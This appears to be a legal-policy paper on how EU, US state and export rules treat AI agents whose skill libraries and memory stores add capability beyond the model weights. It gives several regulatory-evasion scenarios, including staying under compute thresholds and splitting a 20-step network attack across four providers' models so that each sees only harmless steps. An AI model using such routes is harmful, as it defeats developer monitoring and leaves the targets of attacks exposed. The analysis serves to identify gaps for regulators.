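A provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it must also agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. A firm that hosts the agent's memory store would need such an agreement, but someone who publishes a skill under a free and open-source licence would not. The Omnibus adds fines for failing to make a required agreement.

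### Substantial modification and planned changes

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

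The concept of substantial modification comes from product law. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares it with the EU's Machinery Regulation, under which an unplanned change is substantial if it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. By contrast, a new danger counts under the AI Act only if it affects compliance with one of the listed requirements or changes the system's purpose. A hiring agent that learned to break into networks would not obviously meet that test. The best argument that it did would be that its risk management, which must consider foreseeable misuse, was no longer adequate.

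Under Article 43(4), if a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications when the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) requires developers of these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs to later decisions.

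Both provisions depend on whether an agent with fixed weights can "continue to learn". Nannini and colleagues use "continuous learning" for changes to the model's weights or decision boundaries, and treat memory separately. But Article 43(4) refers to systems that learn, not models, and Recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. An agent that saves a procedure and uses it next time adapts in this way, so the wider reading, which counts such changes to memory as learning, is more convincing.

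Nannini and colleagues sort changes in an agent's behaviour into three groups. Choosing tools from a documented list or retrieving documents is normal operation if the provider assessed it beforehand. Learning that changes the weights may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it. The hardest cases are gradual shifts, such as memory changing what an agent does or new combinations of tools taking it beyond its documented uses.

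They trace the difficulty to the product rules behind the Act, which were written for separate events such as a software update, whereas a store can grow without any such event. They propose treating the agent's changing state as a series of versions. The provider would save snapshots of the tool list, memory and permissions at fixed intervals, compare behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess the system when the difference passed a set limit. Without these steps, the provider could not tell a real change from ordinary variation in the model's answers.

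### The running example in hiring

Suppose the company sells the same agent in 2028 to rank job applicants. The company states in its technical documentation that the library will grow, that it will run the same 500 test applications every month, and that the agent must agree with an expert panel on at least 90% of them. If the agent scores 92% in month six, the growth is within the plan, even though the library now holds 3,000 entries. If it scores 84%, the change is outside the plan and the system probably no longer meets the accuracy requirement, so the company would need a new assessment.

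A company that wrote only "the library will grow" would have a much weaker case, because Article 43(4) covers changes to performance as well as to the system, and a promise of growth does not determine performance. Companies therefore benefit from setting limits in advance, whereas under China's filing rules they benefit from vague descriptions.

The rule on feedback loops is also relevant to memory and skills. If an employer has mostly hired from two universities, its agent might save a routine that puts their graduates first. The employer then hires more of them, which makes the routine look successful. Each saved entry is an output that later becomes an input, so the developer would have to look for this bias even though nobody retrained the model.

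The monthly tests would not measure hacking ability. The model layer would still deal with that, through the developer's Model Report.

If the company puts the hiring agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only after "significant changes" in its design. Other units of the same type and model get the same exemption. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. Switching on a memory feature would probably change the design, but a library growing as the company designed it to probably would not. A product launched with an empty library a month before that 2027 date could therefore remain exempt for years.

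In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues argued that a high-risk agent could not legally be sold in the EU if its provider could not trace its changes. They expected the rules to apply that August. For most listed uses, the rules now apply from December 2027, so their conclusion will hold only from then, and not for older products whose designs haven't changed.

Privacy law may push companies towards the same kind of design sooner. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority advised companies in February 2026 to separate an agent's memory by user and purpose, limit how long they keep it, and make it possible to delete. But a provider that keeps old snapshots to trace changes may also be keeping personal data that somebody has asked it to delete.

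### Where a gap remains

The largest gap is for an agent that isn't high-risk and is built on another firm's model. Suppose a small firm buys access to the model in the running example, builds its own scaffold and fills the library with 3,000 network routines. It used far too little compute to become a model provider, and its general assistant is not on the high-risk list. The model's developer must consider foreseeable uses but can't test a private library it can't see, so nobody would have to run the hazardous-capability tests on the complete product.

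Other EU laws do not fill this gap. The Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to protect their products from attack, but Nannini and colleagues point out that it cannot require an agent itself to do no harm. They also think the general product safety law probably does not cover standalone software. A revised product liability directive, which takes effect in late 2026, covers software and AI, but it deals with compensating victims after the harm is done.

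The Commission could settle several of the other questions through guidance. Article 96 requires it to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was preparing them, along with guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. The guidelines could state that a system with fixed weights "continues to learn" if it saves and reuses its own procedures. They could also state that a plan under Article 43(4) must include limits on performance, a testing interval, and a way to restore an earlier version of the store.

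The AI Office could tell companies to test models with a filled store attached when they prepare a Model Report, and to rerun those tests for each six-month update. The Commission could also add a capability measure to the one-third rule, so that a large rise on standard dangerous-capability tests would count as a significant change however little compute it took. The new measure would cover the small firm with the network routines only if the Commission also accepted that adding a library modifies a model. That is difficult because the Act separates models from systems, so a new testing duty for providers of agents would be more reliable, but it would need legislation.

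## Staying below a compute threshold by moving capability out of the weights

The EU's one-third rule is weak because a company can add a lot of ability while using few operations that the law counts. A developer could exploit the same weakness in the American laws by training a model to just under 10^26 operations and getting the rest of the ability from a skill library, a better scaffold or more computing per answer. The result would not count as a frontier model under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, and those laws would not apply to the developer unless it had trained another model above the threshold.

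### What goes into the total

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California and New York add up compute in the same way, and that both include later fine-tuning. President Biden's 2023 order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos warned that a developer could stop training below the threshold, then fine-tune the model heavily on general material until it matched a larger model. The state laws have closed that loophole, but three others remain.

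The first is filling a skill library. As in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a checker scores the attempts. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely, whereas the scaffold saves the successful procedures in the library. The laws explicitly count compute used for reinforcement learning, but on the narrow reading of "model" they don't count compute used to fill a library. Suppose a developer planned 4 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 7 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, a total of 1.1 × 10^26. If it moved 2 × 10^25 operations from reinforcement learning to filling a library, the counted total would drop to 9 × 10^25 and the model would fall outside the law.

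The developer can also use more computing for each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or generating many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary approach, and finds that none addresses this kind of computing. The state laws do not count it either.

Improving the scaffold adds almost nothing to the compute total under any reading of the threshold. Most of the cost is engineers' time, and the test runs do not train a model.

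### A worked total

Suppose another invented developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Before release, it uses a further 10^25 to have the finished model practise on trial tasks and save what works. This practice takes about 1,700 times as much compute as building the library in the running example. It would cost about $7 million at the price Heim and Koessler used for training.

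| Way of counting | What goes in | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First training only, a possible reading of the 2023 order | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| State laws, narrow reading | First training and reinforcement learning | 7 × 10^25 |
| State laws, broad reading | The same, plus the library runs | 8 × 10^25 |
| Effective total with a fivefold gain | 5 × 7 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^26 |

None of the legal totals reaches 10^26. Even on the broad reading, the developer could triple the compute it uses for the library before reaching the threshold.

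The last row multiplies the compute that went into the weights by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement as the library. It leaves out the compute used for the library runs because the gain already reflects what they achieved. With a fivefold gain, the system performs like a model trained with 3.5 times the threshold compute. A gain of only 1.43 would make it perform like a model trained at the threshold.

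Gains of that size were common in Davidson and colleagues' review, but each was usually limited to one kind of task. A library of network routines might let the system match a much larger model at network tasks but not at anything else. That would still matter for a law about catastrophic risk, since one dangerous skill can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The plan would achieve nothing in the EU, where the threshold is 10^25 and every total in the table is above it.

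### Paying at training or paying per answer

Extra computing per answer can replace a lot of training. Pistillo and Villalobos take as their baseline the computing per answer of a model of a given size trained in the most efficient way. Using 100 to 1,000 times that baseline usually does as much as about 100 times more training compute, after which most abilities stop improving. Mathematics and coding keep improving for longer, and using 100,000 to a million times the baseline on them does as much as about 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

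Ansari gives a hypothetical example of this trade. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a system that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that their estimates of compute savings come from experiments designed for other purposes.

They think the expense may discourage developers, who would have to pay it again for every answer. A model with one trillion weights uses about 2 × 10^15 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If the developer uses 100 times as much computing per answer, the extra computing passes 10^25 operations after about 50 million answers, which a popular service would reach quickly. The expense would matter much less to someone who needed only a few hundred answers to plan an attack.

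A developer pays to build a skill library once, whereas longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. A saved program can also make later answers cheaper because the model no longer has to work out the procedure. A company that wanted to stay under the threshold while serving millions of customers would therefore have more reason to build a library than to pay for longer reasoning.

Ansari draws a general rule from the trade between training and running compute. A control such as checking customers' identities works about equally well at either stage if developers cannot easily shift work between them. If they can, a control at one stage misses the work moved to the other. Ansari concludes that regulators will need evidence from the hardware, such as the location of the chips, because both stages depend on it. Hardware records could reveal a practice run of 10^25 operations, but not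 how much the library had improved the system. They would probably miss a library that took as little compute to build as the one in the running example.

### Distillation and New York's lost clause

Distilling a small model from a large one is a related way to stay below a threshold. The ability still ends up in the weights, but putting it there takes less compute, up to about ten times less by Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate.

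They describe a developer that trains a large "incognito" model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it. Under the state laws, training the large model would make the company a frontier developer. If its revenue were high enough, it would also have to summarize for the state any assessments of risk from using that model internally. But the smaller model would not be a frontier model, so the company could release it without a transparency report.

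The first text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), closed this route by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the final training run cost more than $5 million in compute. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the main threshold.

The duties fell only on large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would therefore have made a frontier model without taking on any duties. The text also defined distillation as a way of training. Loading 3,000 skills written by a frontier model into a smaller model involves no training, so the clause would not have applied.

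Another part of the first text came closer to covering libraries and longer reasoning. It required developers to describe how they tested whether a frontier model could become more dangerous if someone combined it with other software or ran it with "increased computational resources". This requirement applied only to models the law already covered.

The March 2026 amendment repealed the whole text. Its replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no distillation clause in its definition of a frontier model, probably because New York was copying California. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) had pointed out in January that California's law does not explicitly cover distilled models. The replacement also added the clause that counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the first text had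 not mentioned.

### Would anyone do this?

There seems to be no documented case of a developer using these methods to avoid a law. Pistillo and Villalobos describe the loopholes as potential and do not name a company that has exploited one. Such a case would also be hard to spot, because an outsider could not easily tell a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations from one of 1.1 × 10^26. Companies do not necessarily disclose the exact compute they used for training, or even track it, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

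The leading laboratories cannot escape the state laws this way, because they have already trained models above the threshold. They could still reduce their duties, because many duties apply to one frontier model at a time, including the transparency reports described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If a large laboratory released the system in the worked total alongside its flagship, it would not have to publish a transparency report on that system, although the system might be better than the flagship at some dangerous tasks.

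A newcomer has a stronger incentive to stay below the threshold, because it could avoid the laws altogether, but the strength of that incentive depends on its revenue. A frontier developer earning less than $500 million a year only has to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, and avoiding those duties is hardly worth limiting a model's size. A rich company that is new to frontier AI, such as a large retailer or software firm, would avoid more. If it trained one model above the threshold, it would need a safety framework and risk assessments, and in New York it would also have to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the new office's costs. The federal bill's middle tier, with its low revenue threshold, would give well-funded start-ups a similar incentive.

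However, staying below the threshold can leave a company with a less capable system, because a library can also help a larger model. If the gain were fivefold in both cases, a competitor that trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and attached the same library would have a system equivalent to one trained with 10^27. That is almost three times the 3.5 × 10^26 in the worked total, and few companies would give up that much capability just to avoid paperwork.

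Companies are more likely to end up below the threshold by accident than by design. A developer might find that spending another $7 million on practice runs improves its product more than another $7 million of training would, and stop training at 7 × 10^25 for that reason. The public would face the same risk as if the developer had planned to stay below the threshold.

### Counting the runs

One remedy is to count more of the compute toward the threshold. Providers already meter the tokens in every request, and the four that Ansari studied also count reasoning tokens, so they could keep the necessary records. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* argues that any measure should include the compute used to run models, and cites an estimate that companies use about four times as much compute for running models as for training them. But counting all of the compute used to run a model would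 measure its popularity as much as its ability. At that ratio, the developer in the worked example would use 2.8 × 10^26 operations to serve its customers, and its model would pass the threshold even if the library were useless.

Lawmakers could count only the runs that fill a library the developer supplies. In the worked total, that gives 8 × 10^25 operations, still below the threshold. The danger depends on what the developer's work produced, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

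Pistillo and Villalobos would convert extra compute per answer into the training compute it replaces and add that to the model's training total. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 1,000 times its normal compute per answer would count as one trained with 10^26. The conversion rate differs between tasks, and they acknowledge that regulators would struggle to monitor the hundreds of models large enough to benefit from extra compute in mathematics and coding.

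### Lowering the threshold

Another option is a lower threshold for models that get more ability from the same training. Ord suggests that the law might cover models above about 10^24 operations if their developers have further trained them to use a lot of computing per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold to 10^25 for distilled models, or cover any model distilled from one above the threshold. They counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, so the burden would have been small then, but it would be larger now. Most leading models also get the kind of further training Ord describes, so his lower threshold could soon become the main one.

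The federal bill would make this remedy harder to use. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act on Rep. Trahan's website, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, and would review at least every two years whether an increase was warranted. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong commentary, also notes this limit.

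The restriction fits badly with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary would have to set a threshold that covers models presenting catastrophic risk and excludes those that do not, taking into account better algorithms and hardware. By Ansari's figure, better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given ability on the hardest tests about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. Supporters of the bill can reply that an official with power to lower the threshold could bring thousands of small firms under federal rules without a vote in Congress. Allowing the official to lower it only to a fixed minimum, such as 10^25, would meet that concern.

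### Rules against avoidance, and tests of capability

Tax codes often have a general rule against arrangements made mainly to avoid tax. A frontier law could similarly treat a model as above the threshold if its developer had moved work out of training mainly to stay below it. Neither New York's amended definitions nor those in the federal bill include such a rule. The rule would help if internal emails showed the plan, and it might deter a large company with many employees who could report it. But a developer could usually point to an ordinary commercial reason, since a skill library is often the cheaper way to improve a product. The rule also would not apply to companies that fell below the threshold by accident.

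A capability trigger would apply the law to any system that passed a set share of hazardous-capability tests. This avoids the question of motive, and it would not matter whether the ability came from training, distillation, a library or longer reasoning. But it is hard to decide who has to run the tests, because a company that the law doesn't cover has no duty to find out how dangerous its product is.

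The most workable answer is probably a version of Heim and Koessler's filter, in which developers above a compute threshold must run tests and their duties depend on the results. The threshold would be lower, such as the EU's 10^25 operations, and developers would test their systems with the library attached. The developer in the worked total would have to test under this rule, however the state counted its library runs. A company could still avoid testing by training a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and attaching a library worth a fivefold gain. Its system would match a model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations, less than half of today's American threshold.

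## Agent frameworks and memory providers that trained no model

Even a lower compute threshold would leave out anyone who has never trained a large model. That includes many of the people who give agents memory and skills. They write free software, store other companies' data, run marketplaces for skills, or download a model and run it on their own servers. Reid and colleagues name OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, alongside Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as scaffolds that draw more ability out of models.

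### Who keeps the stores

An agent framework is a scaffold that people can download and connect to a model of their choice. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is an open-source example. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, it works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and many others, and saves procedures as skills for later sessions. The skills go into a folder on the user's computer, where both the user and the agent can change or delete them.

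A company can also point its agents at a shared folder. Nous Research warns that an agent with write access can change the skills it finds there, so one employee's agent could alter a routine that a colleague's agent later loads. According to *hermes agent docs*, an unofficial copy of the documentation, the agent writes a reusable skill without being asked after a task that takes five or more tool calls, and a "curator" function later merges overlapping skills and archives old ones.

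The same copy mentions plug-ins that connect Hermes to outside memory providers, such as Honcho. A hosting provider keeps memories on its own servers and searches them when the agent sends a request. The customer's agent usually decides what to add, but the provider could also change or delete entries. One provider may hold stores for thousands of customers.

ClawHub is a public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each release of a skill, including any scripts and templates, is a separate version that nobody can edit. Anyone with an old enough GitHub account can publish, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. Automated checks can hold a release back, and moderators can hide skills or ban accounts. Under rules from May 2026, OpenClaw automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported. On Product Hunt, a site where companies promote new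 products, ClawHub is listed as having more than 52,700 tools and 12 million downloads.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the whole system in-house. Hermes can connect to such a model, keeps its memory on the company's machines and sends no usage data back, according to *Hermes Agent*, a website that may not be Nous Research's own. The company's administrators then control the library, and neither the framework's developers nor the model's developer can see it.

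### Why the US definitions leave them out

New York counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that this leaves out companies that only "use, deploy, license, host, or build applications" on other developers' models. California uses the same definition. In the EU, by contrast, a company that sells an agent under its own name is the provider of that system.

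The requirement that the company itself used the compute matters for fine-tuning. If a framework company fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, using another 10^24, the result is a frontier model because its total compute exceeds the threshold. But the company is not a frontier developer, because it used only a hundredth of the threshold amount. This could affect companies like Nous Research, which also releases fine-tuned models, according to *Hermes Agent (Nous Research)*. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text is slightly looser, covering anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Fine-tuners there have more reason to seek legal advice, though Illinois probably meant the same thing as the other two states.

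New York's law requires a disclosure filing only from large frontier developers, though its penalty clause looks broader. The New York State Senate's text allows a penalty of $1,000 a day when "any person" operates a "large frontier model" in the state without the required filing. A company running a downloaded frontier model on servers in New York does operate it, but has nothing to file unless it is a large frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's reading is therefore the better one, and the state's new office could remove any doubt with a rule.

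### The library in four places

Suppose each of these holders in turn has the 3,000-entry library from the running example, and the system still passes 45% of the hazardous-capability tests with the library attached. The model's developer is still a large frontier developer, except in the last row, which allows for a smaller model.

| Where the library is | Who can change it | Holder's duty under the state frontier laws | Duty of the model's developer |
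|---|---|---|---|
| On users' computers, in an agent framework | Each user and their agent | None | Assess risks from deploying the model, and report serious incidents it learns of |
| With a hosted memory service | The customer's agent and the service | None | The same |
| On a skill marketplace | The publisher, by releasing a new version; moderators can hide it | None | The same |
| With a company running an open-weight model | The company and its agents | None | The same if the model is above 10^26 operations; otherwise none |

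The library would spread fastest from the marketplace. Moderators could hide it after a complaint, but that would not delete the copies users had already installed. ClawHub seems to check mainly for danger to the person installing a skill. On one listing, the scan checked whether the skill asked for unrelated passwords or broad access to the computer. A well-written program for mapping networks could pass that check. Checking skills one at a time will also miss any danger that comes from combining harmless ones, and 52,700 tools make about 1.4 billion possible pairs.

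A hosted memory service could do the most about a dangerous library because it could test a copy, find the entries responsible and withdraw them from every customer it serves. No state frontier law requires it to check for such entries. Even if a frontier developer owned the service, the developer's safety framework would have to cover only its own frontier models, so a store attached to a rival's model would fall outside the framework.

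If a company hosts the model itself, nobody may have a duty. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so the company could easily choose an open-weight model below the threshold. If it chose one above the threshold, the model's developer would have duties even if it were based abroad, because the laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use. But the developer would not have to publish a new report because the library grew on the company's server.

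### What the model's developer can see

A developer that serves its model over the internet could search each request for signs of an attack, within the limits of its privacy promises to customers, because the request includes any memories and skills the agent has loaded. But a saved program normally runs on the user's machine, so the developer sees only the instruction to run it and whatever result comes back. The developer therefore sees less of the work as programs do more of it.

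Developers see even less when a user switches models. A Hermes user can build a library with one company's model and then use it with another's. If a user splits a 20-step attack evenly among four developers' models, each developer sees only five steps, which might look like routine network maintenance. It would also be hard to say which developer was responsible for the library.

### What the law can still do

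The developer's terms of use are the most direct control. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that California requires a frontier developer to publish any general conditions on the use of its model. The law does not prescribe those conditions or require the developer to enforce them, but a large developer must carry out any monitoring it promises in its safety framework. A developer could close the account of a customer who attached a dangerous library. But its contract is with the account holder, and people can connect a framework to a model with their own accounts, so the framework's makers and the marketplace may have no contract with the developer.

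The duty to assess catastrophic risk reaches further. California's definition counts only the developer's own use of the model, so customers' use matters only if it falls under "deployment", which includes letting outsiders combine the model with other software. Connecting the model to a framework and a skill library fits that description well. The risk must also be foreseeable, and a developer could hardly claim that it didn't foresee the use of outside skills when one marketplace reports 12 million downloads. The developer cannot test private libraries, but it could run its hazardous-capability tests on the model with popular frameworks and the most downloaded skills installed, though the law doesn't specifically require this.

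A frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" its models, even when someone else's software played a part. California's deadline runs from discovery, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois can start once the developer learns enough to believe an incident has happened. A developer that can't see the store may never learn enough to have to report. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that members of the public can also report incidents to New York's office, so a ClawHub moderator or a memory company could do so voluntarily. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

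Sector rules apply no matter who trained the model. The New York office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. If a bank keeps an agent's library on its servers, the department could ask how the bank controls what the agent saves. Such rules mainly protect the bank and its customers, not strangers whose networks the agent might attack. New York's rules on AI companions and its new chatbot law for minors, which The Paypers describes, are also narrower because they protect the people talking to the chatbot.

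General law covers some of what the frontier laws do not. New York's frontier law leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so a victim could still sue a store holder for negligence, and prosecutors could charge an attacker regardless of which library the attacker used. A marketplace would probably defend itself with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from many claims over what their users post. An open-source project could argue that it gave its software away and did not control how people used it. The hosted memory service would be an easier target for a lawsuit under Kolt's test of who could best have prevented the harm, because it held the entries.

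A bill in Illinois could shift more of these claims onto store holders. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would exempt a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. According to the bill's synopsis, only developers of frontier models would get this protection. Victims would then have more reason to sue the framework or memory provider, which would usually have much less money to pay them.

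### Whether to extend the duties

The best reason to regulate store holders is that they can often see and remove what makes a system dangerous when the model's developer cannot. Some would have little extra work to do. ClawHub already keeps versions, scans releases and hides skills, so a duty to withdraw dangerous skills and report serious incidents would mostly formalise its current practice. California's legislators also accepted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need further legislation. Their reasoning about models applies equally to a small company with a dangerous library.

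In the same findings, the legislature warns against burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the burden could be heavy for open-source projects. A framework's authors may be a few volunteers who don't know who uses their program. To monitor users' libraries, they would have to make the software send private data back to them, which many people choose local software to avoid. An open-source licence would also let users remove the monitoring code, and those most likely to do so would include the people the rule was meant to catch.

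These are good objections to a duty on everyone who writes a framework, but they are weaker objections to a duty on companies that store libraries for other people. A law could cover only those hosts, leaving out software authors and people who keep a library on their own computers. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, is an example of how to add a category like this. As introduced, it would require large chatbot providers, as well as frontier developers, to publish and follow a safety plan.

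Downloads or customer numbers would be a better measure of a host's size than revenue, because a free marketplace can have millions of downloads and no income. Using them could also bring a popular volunteer project under the law, but lawmakers could limit its duties to keeping old versions, removing entries that officials have found dangerous and reporting incidents it knows about. New York's new research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently, and it could take on the expensive work of testing popular frameworks with widely used skills attached. Large frontier developers already have to share the running costs of the state's AI office, so the state could charge them for this testing too.

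Even a well-funded testing programme would have trouble withdrawing a library that was already public. OpenClaw lets other catalogues use ClawHub's listings if they link back to it, and anyone can copy a folder of text and scripts. If a New York official ordered ClawHub to remove the 3,000 entries, a server in another country could still offer them.

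## Export controls on weights, and the status of prompts, skills and scaffolds

US export controls cover files as well as goods, and they apply to exporters whether or not they have trained a model, including framework developers, memory hosts and skill marketplaces. From January 2025 to November 2026 the rules included a control on model weights, though officials never enforced it. The rules have never included a control specific to skill libraries.

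### Commodities, software and technology

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR sort items into commodities, such as chips; software, meaning programs a computer can run; and technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Technology can take the form of a blueprint, a manual or a conversation.

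The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the number for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. A D in that position stands for software and an E for technology. Items that the regulations cover but the list omits are classified as EAR99. Exporters can usually send these abroad without a licence, except to embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations, or for certain forbidden uses. Exporters normally classify their own items, so BIS never sees most files before they leave.

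Sending software abroad or offering it for download outside the United States is an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export.

### The control on weights

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025, created ECCN 4E091 for model weights. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS treated weights as information rather than software. The control covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from President Biden's 2023 order. It excluded open-weight models and closed models below the threshold, as King & Spalding explain.

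BIS extended the control to weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology. It also warned American cloud companies to look closely when a foreign company's US subsidiary asked them to train an advanced model and hand over the weights, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, gave the instruction not to enforce it. But a year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce completes a formal rulemaking (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)).

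The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule removed 4E091, the classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also removed the related rule on foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Model weights therefore have no classification of their own and probably count as EAR99 unless somebody has published them. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

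### How the rules would classify a store

BIS seems to have issued no guidance on prompts, skill files, memory stores or scaffolds, so applying the official regulatory definitions to them is inference.

| Item | Probable type | When it might need a licence | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Usually neither software nor technology | It contains controlled engineering details | Inference, though the rules clearly cover the details themselves |
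| Skill file | Software for its scripts; technology for instructions about a listed item | It helps run or deliver hacking tools | Inference |
| Memory store | Information, judged entry by entry | An entry records controlled technology | Fairly firm, because technology can take any form |
| Scaffold | Software | Its makers designed it to control attacks, or it contains certain encryption | Firm on type, less so on the rest |

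Export controls can apply to an agent's saved notes, most clearly at an engineering firm. Suppose an agent at a chip factory saves two notes, one with the machine settings for producing a controlled kind of chip and one reminding staff to change a filter every month. The control list covers only technology "required" for a listed item, and the regulations limit that word to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. Only the machine settings meet that test. If the firm's staff abroad can open them, the firm may need a licence, even if it doesn't think of the agent's memory as an export.

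The same test makes a skill library hard to control. A routine that finds a machine's open ports helps an attacker, but it is not peculiarly responsible for any listed function. An exporter who checked the running example's entries one by one could conclude in good faith that none of them is controlled.

### Controls on hacking tools

US export regulations control some tools for breaking into computers. They define "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to extract data or make the computer run outside instructions. ECCN 4D004 covers software "specially designed" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and 4E001 covers technology for developing it, but the regulations do not control intrusion software itself. Exceptions allow researchers to share information about vulnerabilities and responders to deal with an attack, and a separate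 licence exception permits many other exports.

Whether something is specially designed depends partly on its properties and partly on what its makers intended, which they can prove with records from the time. The entries in the running example came from paid network maintenance, so the company would have good records to support its case. The answer could change if somebody picked the 40 entries that make up an attack and added a script to run them in order. That package would be much closer to being covered by 4D004 than the original library, even though the 40 entries themselves would be unchanged.

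### Published material

Technology and software are generally outside the regulations if anyone can obtain them and pass them on without restriction. Posting a file on a public website is enough to meet this test. BIS still controls some published encryption software unless the software meets further conditions, so the exclusion is a policy that BIS can narrow.

An open-weight model that anyone can download, a free scaffold such as Hermes Agent, or a skill on ClawHub should qualify for the exclusion, but a company's private library does not. A company that needed a licence to send a controlled skill to one foreign customer could therefore avoid the requirement by giving the skill to everyone.

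### The library goes abroad

Suppose the developer in the running example is American and sends a copy of its 3,000 entries to an overseas customer, who attaches it to an open-weight model. Sending the copy is clearly an export, but the entries are probably EAR99, so the developer needs no licence for most countries and customers.

The customer can download the model freely. 4E091 would not have applied even while it was in effect, because it excluded open weights. If the new model can use the entries about as well as the old one, the customer now has a system that passes 45% of the hazardous-capability tests. Nobody has exported that system, because the customer assembled it abroad from an unlisted item and a published model. Exporters classify only what they send.

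End-use rules could still apply. An exporter needs a licence to send any item under the EAR, including EAR99 items, if it knows the item is for a military-intelligence agency in China, Russia or certain other countries. Similar rules cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. Other rules bar Americans from giving these users some kinds of help, even with items outside the EAR, so an American engineer could break the law by installing a published library for one of these agencies. These rules depend mainly on what the exporter or helper knows about the user, so a buyer who claims to run an ordinary software firm would raise no alarm unless something in the order looked suspicious.

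It is even less clear whether US export controls apply to a skill library that a foreign company builds abroad with an American model. The regulations cover some foreign products made with US technology, but the rule written for model weights is no longer in effect, and it never mentioned skill libraries.

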